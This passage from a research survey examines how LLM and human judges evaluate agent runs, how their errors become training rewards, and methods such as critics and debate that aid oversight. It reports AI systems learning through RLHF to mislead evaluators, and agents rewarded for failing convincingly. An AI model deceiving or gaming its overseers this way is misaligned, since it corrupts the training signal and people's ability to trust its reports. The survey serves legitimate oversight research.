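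The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and it passed the run. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the run. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run changed about 10% of correct verdicts.

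Notes that stated a conclusion influenced judges much more than notes with a request to check something. Confident wording and a supposed expert source also increased the notes' influence. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, so the bias led judges to reject good work more often than to pass bad work.

Three language models compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into three types.

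| Type of failure | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| Over-trust | It investigated, reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note |
| Hallucination | It invented evidence or an extra requirement to justify the note's conclusion |
| Under-investigation | It searched less and stopped at the first sign that seemed to support the note |

Over-trust, in which a judge had the evidence and interpreted it correctly but gave more weight to the note, accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. The errors of the other two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, were spread more evenly across the three types.

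Telling a judge to investigate more may not solve the problem. In runs where they investigated for longer, the Claude models changed correct verdicts more often and the other two did so less often. This doesn't prove that investigating made the Claude models worse, since difficult cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt.

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. With no remedy, the note led the judge to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts. A one-sentence warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced this to 5%, and general advice on careful checking, drawn from the judge's past work, reduced it to 8%. The other two remedies, making the judge give evidence for every requirement and adding a second review of rejected runs, each reduced it only to 16%.

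The remedies also made the judge less willing to accept correct advice. Each note contradicted the judge's first verdict, so the note was right whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet accepted 30% of these true notes without a remedy, but only 12% when it had also read the warning. Even without a remedy, it distinguished poorly between true and false notes, accepting 18% of the false ones. An overseer could avoid the problem by asking for the judge's own verdict first and then comparing it with the earlier review.

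### What checking costs

Tool-using judges are much cheaper than experts. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), *Agent-as-a-Judge*'s evaluation took about two hours and cost $30.58, while the experts took 86.5 hours and cost $1,297.50. The experts' cost works out at only $15 an hour, so the saving could be larger in practice. But the experts spent a third of their time debating disagreements, which a single reviewer wouldn't do.

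Judges that check the environment cost more than judges that only read. Setia and colleagues' state judge cost about $0.51 per run of general computer use with GPT-4.1 and $0.04 with a cheaper DeepSeek model. At those rates, checking ten million runs would cost roughly $5 million with GPT-4.1 or $360,000 with DeepSeek. Setia and colleagues suggest using the judge once on a broad set of tasks to discover which harms the existing checks miss, then writing cheap programs to detect those harms. They don't recommend it for continuous monitoring.

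Checking also took VeriCUA 97 seconds and 39,200 tokens for a typical phone task, compared with 60 seconds and 16,200 tokens for the script. Developers must also save the environment at the end of each run and prevent the judge from altering it. VeriCUA can use only a fixed list of commands that read data, and its software compares the relevant files before and after each set of checks.

### Work that a judge cannot reopen

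Many results don't stay available for inspection. Shi and colleagues excluded shopping and travel searches from AJ-Bench because prices, ratings and web addresses change too quickly. They also dropped office tasks whose final state differed when they repeated the same actions. Tool-using judges may therefore do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks limited to tasks whose results researchers could reliably reproduce.

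When only a recording remains, a judge can search it but cannot run a new check. VeriCUA couldn't settle 23% of recorded web tasks from its evidence, so it fell back on an ordinary reading of those runs. Saving a copy of the environment before and after the agent's work would help with some gaps, such as deleted files, but someone has to arrange this before the run begins.

Even a perfectly preserved environment may not contain the relevant evidence. In Huyut's simulated bank, a database query would have shown the forbidden withdrawal, but not that the agent had denied it to the customer. With written advice or a research plan, there may be no changed state to inspect, and the only direct check is to see what happens when someone follows it.

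## What happens when readers' verdicts train the agent, and does assistance help?

When a wrong verdict on one customer's refund is used in training, it can affect how the agent handles every later refund. Training also rewards the agent for producing whatever its judges accept, so a judge that was fairly accurate at the start may become less accurate as training goes on.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

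Developers train agents on verdicts in two main ways. They can keep the runs that a judge passed and train the next model to imitate them. Or they can turn each verdict into a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and use reinforcement learning to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and the judge passes 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The developer keeps 24 successes and 14 failures, so 14 / 38, or 37%, of the examples show failed work. In general,

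share of failures among kept runs = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *rs*)

where *s* is the agent's success rate, *f* the judge's false positive rate and *r* its recall. If the false positive rate were 2%, the share would fall to about 6%. Even if this stricter judge also passed only 40% of the successes, the share would be just 10%. The developer would have fewer examples, but most of them would be good. On harder tasks, where the agent succeeds in only 10% of runs, the original judge would produce a training set in which 69% of the examples are failures.

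Rewards can magnify a single mistake. A common method called GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts at a task fail but the judge passes one by mistake. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the passed run gets a normalized score of about 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If the judge had rejected all 16, every attempt would have scored the same and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. So when an agent can't yet do a task, everything it learns from pass-or-fail verdicts comes from the judge's mistakes.

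In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider false positives worse than false negatives, because a false positive rewards flawed work while a false negative only withholds a reward from good work. The difference is smaller under GRPO, because a good run that the judge rejects scores below average if the judge passes another attempt at the same task, and training then makes the good run less likely.

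### Why training can raise the false positive rate

In the example of 100 runs, the judge passed 14 of the 70 failures and rejected the other 56. Suppose training turns half of those 56 into real successes. The agent now fails 42 times, and the judge still passes 14 of those failures, so its false positive rate rises from 20% to 33% even though the agent has improved a great deal.

If the 28 runs instead become convincing failures, the agent is no better than before, and the judge passes 42 of 70 failures, or 60%. The share of all runs that pass rises from 38% to 60% if the agent improves and to 66% if it doesn't, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would see progress in both cases.

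The reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the result depends partly on which is easier for the agent to learn. When the agent can't do a task, failing more convincingly may be its only way to earn a higher score.

### Models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people approve of. In one task, a small model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

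The evaluators judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, which predict human judgements. One had learned from judgements of similar answers, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and source of reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
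|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, because each question had two possible answers. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't making less effort.

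Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate can't have risen because easily recognised failures became successes. When they rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

However, the models never trained on the evaluators' own verdicts. For programs, the reward depended on the two easiest of the available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

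Later work cast doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut the passages very short during training. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model didn't receive enough text to work out the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

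Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, but gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the full text, but one of the other changes must have stopped the decline.

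They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the model that wrote programs. Wen and colleagues consider limited information a realistic part of human evaluation, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is still uncertain how strong the effect is when the judge has the evidence it needs. An LLM judge that rewards agents after reading only their final messages is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage.

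### Training on the record, on code checks or on both

A more recent experiment by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared training signals for agents. Their system, Agent World Model, generates simulated applications, such as shops and booking services, each with its own database. They used 526 of these to train agents of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B), and rewarded them in three ways.

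In one version, an LLM judge read only the transcript. In another, a program compared the database before and after the run and checked the final answer. In the third, the judge read both the transcript and the program's findings. Wang and colleagues then tested the agents on three benchmarks not used in their training: BFCLv3, which tests the use of software functions; τ²-bench, which has customer-service tasks; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

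| Benchmark and agent size | Untrained | Record only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9% | 51.9% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
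| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

Agents trained on both the record and code checks did best in every case except one, where they tied for best. They were also the only agents that always improved on the untrained model. The largest agent lost more than five points on τ²-bench when trained on the record alone, and slightly more when trained on code checks alone.

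Wang and colleagues write that code checks, which read the database, trained better agents than a judge that reads the transcript, but their results show this in only three of nine comparisons. At 14B, agents trained with the transcript judge did better on all three benchmarks. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, the MCP-Universe scores fit a test of 179 tasks, so the gap between 6.2% and 6.7% is a single task. Still, there is no sign here that code checks always train better agents.

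One reason may be that many of the simulated applications had faults. When a language model inspected 100 of them, it found at least one bug in 74. In one run, the agent had to create a routine, but a fault left the database looking unchanged. The program would have marked this as a failure, while the transcript showed the agent had done what the user wanted. In another run, the agent created a duplicate of an event and added a session to the wrong copy. Every call appeared to succeed, so a judge with only the transcript could easily have passed the run, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed.

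Combining the evidence helped more in Wang and colleagues' study than in Setia and colleagues', where the judge made fewer checks of its own when it also had the record. In Wang and colleagues' study, a program had already run the check, so the judge couldn't skip it.

They call their judge highly reliable, but they measured only how consistent it was, and a judge can consistently make the same mistake. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 runs five times, its verdicts differed on 9 of them.

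### Non-experts helped by a model

Better verdicts would make a better training signal, so researchers have tried to help the people and models that give them. In 2021, Cotra proposed testing such help with a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task or supervise it, and experts only score the result at the end.

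In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version with existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialist exams, or questions about a 5,000-word story they could consult for only five minutes. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that often made mistakes.

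| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the help also made people overconfident on the exams. Their average confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy, to 80%, slightly above it. When four assisted participants combined their answers and were collectively almost certain, they were wrong 19% of the time. Some had accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to question them.

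People needed different help in the two tasks. The story contained the answer, but they had no time to find it, so the model supplied evidence. Participants learned to ask it for a quotation and then look that up in the text. In the exams, the model supplied knowledge, which people couldn't check in the same way.

The experiment reported results from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did far better than the others without help, so the results don't show whether assistance helps stronger readers. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, which overseers of real work rarely learn, but accuracy hardly rose over time.

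Later studies also suggest that help works best when readers can trace it to a source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing requests for court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant cited the relevant parts of the file, and across 204 cases it raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved them time. Their confidence did not rise significantly. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with assisted judges and stresses how hard it is to help people who can already see the answer from a system that is usually right.

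### Critiques of code

A model can also help by pointing out faults in work that a person is about to judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do this for code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

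Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported more nonexistent bugs and more nitpicks than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques found far more bugs than people working alone, and reported fewer false problems than the critic did. They didn't find more bugs than the critic alone, so their main contribution was to remove its mistakes.

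The reviewers could read and run the code, so the critic wasn't giving them evidence they lacked. McAleese and colleagues think people missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know the relevant software libraries. The critic therefore made up for limits in both attention and skill. It also gave reviewers more help than they got in Braz and colleagues' experiments, where they were warned that a flaw existed but not told where it was.

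CriticGPT could also find faults in existing training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference doesn't measure how much critiques helped people find faults, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. False critiques may also have persuaded some raters.

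These tests used short code, without the many files and steps of an agent's run. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether training on the improved verdicts produces a better model. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which training could reinforce.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A single critic may be wrong, so another proposal is to have two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In half the cases, the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

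Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every type of task. Debate also beat a harder baseline, a judge with no help, when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, except with the weakest judge. The debaters quoted the article, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. But judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves.

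Debate gave weaker judges little or no help when nothing was hidden from them, as in mathematics and logic problems. This suggests that debate helped more when judges lacked evidence than when they lacked skill.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an agent reports its own work. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Training on their verdicts could therefore reinforce the consultant's mistakes. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. The experiments involved no training, so they don't show how debaters would behave after learning what persuades the judge.

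Elasky and colleagues found larger benefits two years later, even though their judges could see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The false negative rate stayed about the same. For the judge in the example of 100 runs, this would lower the share of failures in the training set from 37% to between 23% and 27%.

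In the other two combinations, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion. The judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment similarly deferred to a false note. Where the critic did help, it was more accurate than the judge and gave the judge a specific reason to reject a wrong answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

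Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so one critique provided most of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues had also found that judges did as well after one round as after three.

Debate has helped human judges too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Results for LLM judges were mixed. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A method that helps people therefore may not help an LLM judge that replaces them.

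None of these experiments with critics and debaters used long agent runs, but Kenton and colleagues' hidden article resembles a log too long for anyone to read. Two models could each quote the lines that support their side, and a program could confirm that those lines exist. This would help a reader find a failed test among millions of tokens, but it wouldn't help with the refund that Finance supposedly approved by telephone if the agent never searched Jira, because there would be no line to quote.
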